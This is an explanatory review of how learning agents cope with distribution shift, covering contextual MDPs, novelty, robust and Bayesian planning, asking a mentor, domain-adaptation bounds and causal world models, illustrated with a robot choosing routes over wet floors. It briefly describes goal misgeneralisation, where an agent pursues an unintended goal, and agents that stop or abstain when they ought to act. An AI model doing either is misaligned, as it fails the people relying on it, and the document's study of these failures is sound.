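# Preparing learning agents for conditions they were not trained for: robustness, adaptation and counterfactual reasoning

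## What it means to meet conditions an agent was not trained for

A learning agent is a program, sometimes controlling a robot, that chooses actions from what it observes and improves its choices through experience. It gets that experience in a particular setting, such as a simulator, a test track or a fixed set of game levels, and people then use it in a different one. For example, a delivery robot that learned on dry floors may have to cross a wet one. Language-model agents (large language models that act through tools or an interface over many steps) face the same problem when the software they operate differs from the software used in their training.

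A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it was trained on. Engineers can prepare for a shift by training the agent to generalise, or they can build an agent that adjusts once the shift has happened. A further question is whether it helps an agent to reason about what would have happened had things been different.

### Agents, rewards and a robot with two routes

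Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, based on the results. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward.

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that transition given s and a, and p(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims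 to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), often with later rewards counting for less. If sensors show only part of the state, the description also includes a function from states to observations, and the policy must choose actions based on those observations.

Take a robot with two routes to the same door. The fast route pays +10 if the robot stays upright and −20 if it slips. The slow route always pays +4. In training the robot slips on 5% of its fast trips, so the fast route is worth

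0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

on average, and any competent learning algorithm will settle on it. On a wet floor the robot slips 40% of the time, and the same sum comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. In general, with a slip probability of q, the fast route is worth 10 − 30q. That equals 4 when q is 0.2, so fast is the better choice only below a 20% chance of slipping.

A robot that keeps taking the fast route on the wet floor therefore loses 6 points a trip compared with the slow route. This loss is its regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual conditions. The figure of 8.5 was correct for the floor the robot trained on, so the loss does not come from a mistake in training.

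### The hidden context

A single MDP has only one T, so it cannot describe a robot that meets both floors. A contextual MDP can, because it adds a variable c, the context, which might stand for friction, the layout of a building or the rules of a game. The environment draws a context from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode, and in Kirk and colleagues' definition the context then stays fixed until the episode ends. Rewards, transitions, starting states and observations may depend on the context, but the set of actions is the same in every context.

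An agent is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI, the context is the random seed from which the program builds a level. Researchers usually train the agent on 200 seeds and test it on the full range. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent learned from, along with their frequencies. Situations that are absent from that distribution, or unlikely under it, are out-of-distribution (OOD). A held-out environment is one that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing. A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no practice or retraining in the test environment.

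A common measure is the generalisation gap, which is the return on the training contexts minus the return on the testing ones. When robots are trained on dry floors and tested on wet ones, the gap is 10.5 for a robot that always takes the fast route and zero for one that always takes the slow route, though the slow robot earns 4.5 points less than the fast one on every dry trip. A policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out, so the gap has to be read alongside the test return.

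An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it observes the context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example in which context and action are each 0 or 1 and the agent earns a point only when they differ. If the context is hidden and its two values are equally likely, either action earns half a point on average, and more training cannot improve on that. An agent that sees the context can earn the point every time.

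The robot has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 30% of its training floors are wet and it cannot tell which. Always going fast then averages 5.35 points and always going slow earns 4, so the robot learns to go fast on every floor, including the wet ones. It would learn to go slow everywhere only if more than about 43% of the floors were wet. A robot that could tell the floors apart would average 7.15 points. Adding wet floors to the training is therefore not enough to make this robot slow down on them.

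Outside the laboratory, the context can change during an episode. Biedenkapp describes a robot that steps off a path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes at once, then stays roughly constant until the robot steps back. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that happen between training and use from changes that happen during use.

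An agent can also leave its training distribution when the world hasn't changed. *When to ASK* (2026) points out that this can happen even from a familiar starting state, because each action leads to the next situation and small oddities can build up over an episode. Wibowo and colleagues wouldn't count this as a shift, because their definition requires a change in some mechanism that generates the interaction. It is a shift under the wider definition above, and the agent faces much the same difficulty as it would if a mechanism had changed.

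### Four kinds of shift

A shift in observations seems the mildest kind. The world works as before but looks different to the agent, perhaps because it is night instead of day, the lens is scratched or the camera is at a new angle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes these sensory shifts from changes in how the environment behaves, such as less grip on a car's tyres.

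Changes of the second sort are shifts in dynamics, where the same action in the same state has different results. The wet floor is an example. It may not shine, and even if it does, a robot that has never seen a wet floor has no experience linking shine to slipping.

Rewards or goals can also change. If the robot is carrying glass and a slip loses 120 points instead of 20, the fast route is worth only 3.5 on a dry floor and the slow route is better, even though the floor is the same. Without some sign of the new goal, the agent will keep pursuing the old one. A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even if the intended goal has not changed, because two goals may have required the same behaviour throughout training but require different behaviour in the new conditions.

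The last kind of change is the appearance of new entities, which are objects or other agents that were absent from training. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, illustrate such changes with chess, using a board with extra columns or an opponent who plays an opening the program hasn't met. Formally, a new entity changes the possible states and usually the dynamics too, so it could be classed under the other kinds. It deserves separate treatment because it may not be a new value of a familiar quantity, as a change in friction from 0.8 to 0.3 is. For example, a robot trained in an empty corridor hasn't learned any scale on which a forklift could be placed.

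Wibowo and colleagues divide the sources of change slightly differently, into the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards, and the implementation of the policy. The last covers cases where the same learned policy acts differently because it runs at lower numerical precision or on other hardware. They also show that shifts can mask each other when combined. Before the change, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Afterwards, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" in 70% of its starts. The agent can't detect the change from those first images, and gets evidence of it only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

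Researchers have studied some of these kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues listed, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. They attribute this largely to convenience, since rearranging or repainting a simulated room is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable laws. The imbalance matters because an agent's success with one kind of change does not show that it will handle another. A robot that copes with glare, for example, may still fail on wet floors. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best in every case.

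### Variation someone foresaw, and novelty nobody did

Even within a familiar kind of shift, some test conditions are much further from training than others. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. Testing it with both at 0.5 is harder, because the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, and they see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to act correctly there. The agent would also need prior knowledge, an assumption about how the contexts vary, or a way to adapt during the test.

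But even the extrapolation test uses friction and gravity, which are settings somebody built into the simulator. Novelty in the strict sense is a change that was absent from the training data and that the designers did not anticipate. The research area that studies it is called open-world AI, and the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme in this area called SAIL-ON. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes the programme's announcement, which defines a situation as novel if it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. The paper's everyday examples are plumbing that stops working and a car that breaks down.

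Under that definition, novelty is relative to an agent. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment, includes a change that flips the layout of a room. An agent that navigates by a stored layout can no longer find its way, while one that steers by laser range-finding may not detect the change. The boundary between novelty and ordinary variation is also blurry. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of a missile that flies 51 km when the agent's model puts the maximum at 50. The flight is technically novel if the agent has no notion of slight variation, but anyone building a system for the real world should expect such small deviations.

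A test set drawn up by the designer measures mostly how an agent handles conditions the designer foresaw. To test a robot on wet floors, the designer must first think of wet floors and then write code that makes the robot slip. A designer who has thought of wet floors has very likely also put some into the training or chosen the sensors with them in mind. Whatever the designer failed to imagine is missing from both the training and the test, so the designer cannot detect the omission from a good score.

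Random generation widens the range of conditions but doesn't remove the difficulty, because a seed only selects among possibilities that someone programmed into the generator. When training draws on the full range of seeds and testing uses a few held-out ones, Kirk and colleagues regard the result as little more than a check against memorising. Such tests do include some surprises, because a generator can produce combinations that nobody had pictured.

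Holder and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier work on novelty, that the people who evaluated an agent had often designed it too. They describe a firewall between the two groups as the remedy. The evaluator then still foresees the change, but the agent's designer does not. Designers cannot simply write a longer list of expected conditions because, as *NovPhy* (2023) notes, developers can predict only some novel situations.

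### Stay robust, adapt, or stop and ask

Robustness means maintaining performance under a shift without changing the policy. Designers usually pursue it through domain randomisation, training the policy in simulators whose physics and appearance vary at random. The drawback depends on the designer's objective. A policy that does best on average may do badly in particular environments, like the robot that runs on every floor because only 30% are wet. A policy that does best in the worst case takes the slow route everywhere and loses 4.5 points on each dry trip. Biedenkapp makes both criticisms in general terms. However, a fixed policy is easier to check. Kirk and colleagues observe that engineers may have to repeat an expensive audit each time a policy updates.

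Adaptation means changing behaviour in response to evidence gathered in the new conditions. The robot takes the fast route, slips twice and switches routes. Two or more slips in the first three trips would happen about 0.7% of the time on a dry floor and about 35% of the time on a wet one, so the robot can learn a good deal from three trips, though it falls in the process. An agent can adapt without changing its network, because a policy with a memory can act differently after different histories. Meta-learning aims at this ability by training an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly.

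Some mistakes cannot be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can only find out which is which by trying one. Trial and error doesn't help because a wrong choice is permanent, and neither does caution, since avoiding an action may mean missing the high reward.

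They let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do, when it recognises an unfamiliar state. The agent may reuse what it learned in similar states, with less confidence the less similar they are. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's total shortfall against the mentor (its regret) and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so both shrink towards zero per step. The mentor need not be perfect. The result depends on having a mentor to ask and a sound measure of similarity. The similarity measure can fail, as it does with the mirrored camera, because an unfamiliar situation doesn't always look unfamiliar.

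The agent can also ask a language model for help instead of a person, as a reinforcement-learning agent does in *When to ASK* when it meets unfamiliar states. Language-model agents must also decide when to act and when to hold back, for instance when a request is ambiguous or a tool has failed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures this with paired tasks, where the agent should act in one and hold back in the other, so an agent that always stops fails half of them.

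### Seeing, doing and imagining

Adapting well seems to require some grasp of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) formalize in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Taking an aspirin for a headache can illustrate all three.

Observation means looking through records to see how often people who took an aspirin still had a headache an hour later. The records may make aspirin look useless, because the people with the worst headaches are the most likely to take one. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. For example, a randomised trial shows what happens to headaches when we give people aspirin. A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. If Anna took an aspirin and her headache went, the counterfactual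 question is whether it would have gone without the aspirin, with everything else, including chance, the same.

The trial doesn't settle Anna's question. Suppose 70% of people recover within the hour with aspirin and 40% without. Then between 10% and 40% of people would recover either way. So among those who took the aspirin and recovered, between one in seven and four in seven would have recovered without it, and a larger trial of the same kind won't narrow that range. Narrowing it requires assumptions about the mechanism, such as those in a structural causal model, where each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, so that one can compute counterfactuals. The border between the upper two levels is disputed. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) describes the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already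 involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the levels still differ strongly in a technical sense.

Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, which fits the robot because it tries a route and sees what happens. It needs only the chance of slipping on today's floor to choose its next route, which is a reason to doubt that counterfactuals add much. But falls can damage the robot, so it helps to learn more from each one. A robot with a good world model, an internal model of how its environment responds to actions, might estimate after one fall whether it would have stayed upright on a dry floor, and so learn more from that fall than it would by counting slips. If the world model is wrong about wet floors, though, its estimate will be wrong too.

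Several kinds of evidence show how agents handle conditions they were not trained for. Mathematical results establish what an agent can and cannot achieve under stated assumptions. Experiments in simulation and on robots let researchers change one condition at a time, but only conditions they thought to change. Transfer studies similarly test language-model agents on unfamiliar tasks and software. Blind tests hide the change from the agent's designers. Records from deployed systems include changes that no experimenter chose, but the cause of a failure is usually much less certain.

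## Theory: what can be guaranteed before the new conditions are seen

No theorem can guarantee good performance under arbitrary new conditions. If the floor, the rewards and the meaning of the camera image can all change without limit, every policy will fail under some change. Every guarantee therefore assumes something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones, and its usefulness depends a good deal on whether anyone can check that assumption in time.

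### How far an error rate carries over

The best-known guarantee concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier that learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and then works in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then serves a new one. For any classifier h in the class H that the learning algorithm can choose from, they prove that

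target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is how often h is wrong on source inputs. The divergence, d, depends only on the inputs of the two settings, not their labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs in H, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

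To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the source, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most this disagreement rate plus the target error of h*. Suppose h is wrong on 3% of source inputs, the largest gap in disagreement (½d) is 10 percentage points, and h* has a source error of 1% and a target error of 3%. Then h is wrong on at most 3 + 1 + 10 + 3 = 17% of target inputs.

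Designers can measure the source error before deployment, but estimating d requires a sample of target inputs, which can be unlabeled. Unlabeled inputs are not enough to estimate λ, because it depends on the target labels, and anyone with plenty of those could measure the target error directly. The bound therefore cannot be calculated for a target that nobody has sampled.

The mirrored camera described earlier shows why comparing inputs is not enough. The mix of images was the same before and after the change, so d is zero. But a classifier that reads the robot's side from the image goes from always right to always wrong. Any classifier that is right about an image in one setting is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1. The bound therefore allows a target error of 100%.

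*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which of three assumptions a learner can do without: that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier in H has low error in both settings, and that any given input has the same label probabilities in both. If either of the first two fails, the other two do not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks labelled target examples. The third is not enough by itself because the target inputs may lie where the source had none, which leaves the learner with no source labels to apply to them.

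Collecting more data has limits too. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they study, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often easy to collect.

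A few labelled target examples help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the difference between the settings matters less as α rises. But a small target sample gives a noisy estimate of the target error, which limits how large α can usefully be.

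Recent guarantees for language models also do not extend to new conditions without examples from them. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. By compressing what training changed in the model to very few bits, they guarantee an accuracy within 6–11% of the measured one on new problems from the training distribution. For a different distribution they need labelled examples from it, and they do not cover environments whose behaviour shifts between training and use. With 1,000 examples marked right or wrong, a standard calculation leaves a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is useful, but it means testing the model in the new conditions.

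### Planning for the worst case

An agent's actions affect which input comes next, whereas a classifier's answers usually do not. Robust Markov decision processes account for this effect and require no data from the new conditions. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory. The designer replaces the single transition function T with a set U of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over U.

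In an ordinary MDP, the value V(s) of a state is the expected return from there under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over next states s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The equation takes the best action and adds up its immediate reward and the value of wherever it leads. The robust version inserts a minimum:

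V(s) = max over a of min over T in U of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

A computer can solve either equation by starting from arbitrary values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

For the robot with two routes, suppose U contains every slip probability q from 5% to 40% on the fast route. The fast route is worth 10 − 30q points, so its worst case is −2. The robust choice is therefore the slow route, which guarantees 4 points but earns 4.5 fewer than the fast route on every dry floor.

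The designer has to choose U before the robot is used on the floor, and the guarantee covers only the conditions in U. If the designer had assumed slip rates of at most 15%, the fast route's worst case would have been 5.5 and the robot would have taken it. On a floor with a 40% slip rate, it would then average −2, 7.5 points below the supposed minimum. A larger U covers more conditions but makes the robot more cautious. If U also includes floods that block the slow route, every route may have a bad worst case. Knowing which mechanisms can change helps the designer choose U, which is one reason the theorems on what an agent must know about cause and effect matter.

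The equation also requires rectangularity, which means the worst T can be chosen separately for each state and action. This keeps the calculation manageable but can make the plan more pessimistic. For example, a building might have one leaking pipe that wets either the hall or the stairwell, but never both. A rectangular set cannot exclude the case where both are wet, so the robot plans for a building in which both are wet.

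### When it pays to find out

Worst-case planning does not use information about how common wet floors are. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) instead look for the policy with the best average result, given the uncertainty that remains after training. An agent trained in a limited number of environments cannot know exactly how the next one will behave, because several possibilities fit its experience equally well. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over MDPs, which they obtain by updating a prior on the training data.

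Each test episode then begins with a random draw of one MDP from that distribution, and the agent acts without being told which one it is. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, even if the agent observes the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the agent lacks knowledge of which MDP it is in. They prove that if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

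Suppose training has left the robot with a 20% chance that the next floor is wet, and that it can test the floor before setting out, at a cost of 1 point. If it tests and then takes the better route, it averages

0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 6.6.

Always going fast averages 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6.4, and always going slow earns 4.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average at 20% wet | Largest regret |
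|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 8.5 | −2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Always slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Test, then choose | 7.5 | 3 | 6.6 | 1 |

Testing has the best average score, although it is not the best choice on either floor. A robot that knew the floor was dry would score one point more by going fast, and one that knew it was wet would score one point more by going slow. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. Training that rewards only the best behaviour in environments the agent has already identified therefore gives it no reason to learn to test.

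The advantage in this example is small and depends on the numbers. Testing is the best of the three policies when the chance of a wet floor lies between one in six and seven in nine. But if the floor stays the same for ten trips, one test is enough for all of them, and testing beats always going fast when the chance of a wet floor exceeds one in sixty.

The robust robot would refuse the test, because its worst case with the test is 3 points, on a wet floor, while going slow guarantees 4. A robot that minimised its largest regret would accept, because testing never leaves it more than 1 point below the best route. So whether an agent should gather information can depend on its objective as well as on the odds.

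Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it misreads more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have worked better.

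Ghosh and colleagues also built a guessing game from clothing photographs. The agent names the item in a photograph, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or time runs out. A standard algorithm learned to repeat a single answer for each photograph, which works in training, where it has learned all the answers. On a new photograph, it may repeat a wrong answer until time runs out. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 80% to "shirt" and 20% to "coat". If it guesses "shirt" and then "coat", it loses 0.2 points on average. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by guessing at random, choosing each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It then guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average. Randomness helps here only because it follows the agent's uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues show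 that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly.

They used this to derive an algorithm, LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from their combination. They trained four policies on 200 levels in each of four Procgen games. LEEP outscored PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on unseen levels in three of the games and roughly matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not. These results suggest that allowing for uncertainty helps, though Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude. Their derivation also covers only policies without memory, which can hedge but cannot remember the result of a test. They suggest that domain randomisation may work partly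 because it hides information from the agent in a similar way.

The theorem's weakness is that it depends on the prior. A robot that puts the chance of a wet floor at 1% will judge the test not worth running, and if that figure is wrong, the theorem no longer applies. If the environment is novel in the strict sense, the prior may give it zero probability.

### Similar environments can still be hard

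Finding the exact best policy for an epistemic POMDP is impractical in all but the simplest problems. Malik, Li and Ravikumar showed in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) that finding a general policy can be hard even when the environments are very similar.

In some families of environments, every episode has H steps and a total reward of at most 1. If rewards differ between these environments by at most x for each action, and transition probabilities by at most y, any policy's value differs by at most H(x + y). In a 50-step task with identical dynamics, reward differences of 0.001 a step can change a policy's total reward by at most 0.05. When the differences are this small, an agent can solve one environment and use the same policy in all of them.

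The problem becomes difficult when the differences between environments are around 1/H. Malik and colleagues show this even under assumptions that make the agent's task easier. The transitions are deterministic and the same in every environment, each environment is easy to solve separately, and the agent can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state. A single policy is also optimal from the starting state in every environment. They call this combination of similar environments and a shared optimal policy Weak Proximity.

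Even so, in some families, finding a policy within 0.25 of the best linear one (a policy that ranks actions by a weighted sum of features) takes on the order of |A|^H or 2^d trials, whichever is smaller. Here |A| is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ trials.

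A fork in a corridor shows why this is difficult. On the left, one route gives a reward of 1 in every building. On the right, each building also has a route that gives a reward of 1, but the route differs between buildings. An agent that calculates the highest reward available from each branch gets the same value for both. It has to search the routes themselves to find out that only the left branch has one that works in every building, and the number of routes doubles with every further fork.

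Malik and colleagues then assume that a single policy is nearly optimal from every state in every environment, a stronger condition they call Strong Proximity. This rules out the misleading right-hand branch. If all the environments also share deterministic transitions, an agent can build a good policy one step at a time. At each step it samples some environments, estimates how much reward each action could lead to in each one, and keeps the action with the highest average. The number of trials grows only polynomially, and the rewards may differ between environments by any amount, provided the shared policy still exists.

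The positive result requires the dynamics to be the same in every environment, so it does not cover a floor that becomes wet. Malik and colleagues describe this as a toy setting. The negative result concerns the worst case, and typical families of environments may be easier. Still, it shows that closeness of rewards and dynamics, the usual measure of similarity, is not enough to guarantee that learning to generalise is feasible.

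### Fewer internal states

An agent may generalise better if it is forced to ignore most of the differences between situations. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) makes this precise for an agent whose starting states in training and testing need not overlap, though the rules of the environment stay the same. The agent sees only part of the state. A function called an abstraction sorts its possible histories of observations and actions into a finite number of abstract states, and the agent chooses each action based only on the current abstract state.

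Mustakim and Lehnert prove that the agent's loss, compared with the best policy for the test, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error arises when the abstraction groups histories that lead to different rewards or transitions. The estimation error is large if an abstract state behaves differently in the test than it did in training. Both errors count only to the extent that the best policy or the agent's own policy visits the situations where they occur during the test.

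Using a larger number of abstract states reduces the first error but can increase the second, since the agent is more likely to land in a state it learned little about. Under further assumptions, the second error adds a term (k − 1)/(N + k − 1) to the bound, where k is the number of abstract states and N is the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, this term is about 0.9% for 10 abstract states and about 50% for 1,000.

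Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the trade-off with the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. The agent trained from starting points within three steps of the goal, and in one test it started 50 steps away. The abstraction kept only the last few moves and signals. Keeping about four steps gave the fewest mistakes. With one or two, the agent could not work out the direction. With many more, it kept meeting sequences that had never come up near the goal, and then moved at random. They computed the agent's policy by listing the possible sequences, so the experiment isolates the effect of memory length and does not test whether an agent could learn such an abstraction.

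The conditions are demanding. Someone has to supply the abstraction, because the theory does not provide a way to learn it. The formula with k and N also assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and testing are random draws from a uniform distribution. A small abstraction cannot make up for missing experience either. In another of their examples, a sign shows whether the goal is to the left or right, and an agent that has seen only one of the signs fails when it meets the other.

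A wet floor fits this framework if its wetness counts as a hidden part of the starting state. Under an abstraction that ignores wetness, the slip rate is then 5% in training and 40% in the test. The estimation error measures this kind of difference, and more practice on dry floors does not reduce it. As with the domain adaptation bound, nobody can quantify the error without knowing something about the test.

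### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Good average performance over many episodes is of little use to an agent that has only one attempt. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem described earlier, no learner can do well alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that access to a mentor is not always enough either.

Plaut and colleagues model an agent that receives a series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. They also assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one.

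They prove that without a further assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the right action in each independently, so an answer about one section gives no information about any other. Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. If the penalty is the largest that local generalisation allows, with the constant in that assumption set to 1, each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over some 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

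Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Specifically, the class has a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, which are measures of how freely its policies can combine different answers to different inputs. (With the VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) The mentor's answer to one input then carries information about its answers to others. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero as the planned number of steps grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help.

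The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, partly by asking the mentor at random moments. Before it acts on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has recommended that action for a similar enough input, and if not, it asks. Learning keeps the number of wrong actions low, and each one does little harm because the mentor recommended the same action for a similar input.

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward, like a robot that never leaves its dock. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to MDPs, where the agent must also do well. They split its shortfall into two parts: the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it is in. To control the first part, they treat a departure from the mentor's likely next state as the catastrophe to avoid. An agent that stays close to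 the mentor's path in this sense collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the mentor always takes the slow route, the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well.

The agent is also slow to become independent. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the number of questions over N steps grows as N to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 100,000 when n is 2 and more than 500,000 when n is 10. It grows so fast because the agent has to cover the space of possible states with answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand would reduce it considerably.

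The proof also requires the agent to observe the full state and to measure exactly how far it is from states it has asked about. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is still an open problem.

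## Theory: what an agent must know about cause and effect

The guarantees above start from what an agent has, such as data, a set of possible floors or a mentor, and establish how well it can do. Conversely, an agent that does well under a wide range of shifts must have learned something that makes this possible, and several recent theorems are attempts to identify what.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which does well under enough shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This was an open question because agents without a built-in causal model could already handle many tasks and environments, so something other than a causal model might have been enough.

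### The theorem

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision. Its reward, which they call utility, depends on the decision and some of the variables.

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. Drying the floor and moving every object a metre to the left are both local interventions. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with given probabilities.

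Richens and Everitt consider an agent that knows which mixture applies and whose regret is at most δ under every mixture. They prove that the agent's policies, together with the utility function, determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. If δ is zero, the model is exact. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent that knows the shift and has a causal model with small errors can work out a policy whose regret grows in proportion to those errors.

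The theorem covers almost all environments in which no single policy is best under every shift. If the slow route always earned 9 points, more than the fast route averages even on a dry floor, the robot could always take it without knowing anything about floors. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the rewards but never their average.

### Reading a model off a robot's choices

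The proof finds the shifts at which the agent's best action changes. Suppose people carry water into a lobby when it rains, so the floor is wet on 60% of rainy days and 10% of other days. As before, the fast route averages 8.5 points on a dry floor and −2 on a wet one, and the slow route always earns 4. If w is the chance of a wet floor, the fast route averages 8.5 − 10.5w points, so it is better when w is below 3/7.

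An observer knows these payoffs but not how rain affects the floor, and can only describe a shift to the robot and see which route it picks. The robot takes the slow route if rain is certain and the fast route if someone has dried the floor. The observer then tries mixtures in which it rains with probability m and otherwise someone dries the floor. The chance of a wet floor is 0.6m, so the robot switches routes when 0.6m = 3/7, or m = 5/7. The observer knows the 3/7 from the payoffs and divides it by the observed 5/7 to get 0.6, the chance of a wet floor on a rainy day.

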